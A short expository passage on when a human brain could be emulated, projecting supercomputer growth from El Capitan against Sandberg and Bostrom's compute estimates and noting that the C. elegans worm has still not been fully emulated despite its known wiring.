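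Whether scanning or hardware determines when a brain can be emulated depends on how much detail the emulation needs. If supercomputers keep getting three times faster every two years, starting from El Capitan's speed, they would reach the 10^22 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom give for detailed cell physiology in about 16 years, and the 10^25 for small molecules in about 28. The hardware for point neurons would then be ready long before the brain map, the hardware for cell physiology slightly before it, and the hardware for small molecules several years after it. Memory and the links between chips improve more slowly than arithmetic, so hardware could take longer at every level of detail.

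The Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades for a human emulation is consistent with these rough calculations. But a map and a fast computer may not be enough. Any laptop has the computing power to run the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, yet there is still no complete emulation of it 40 years after researchers published its wiring diagram.
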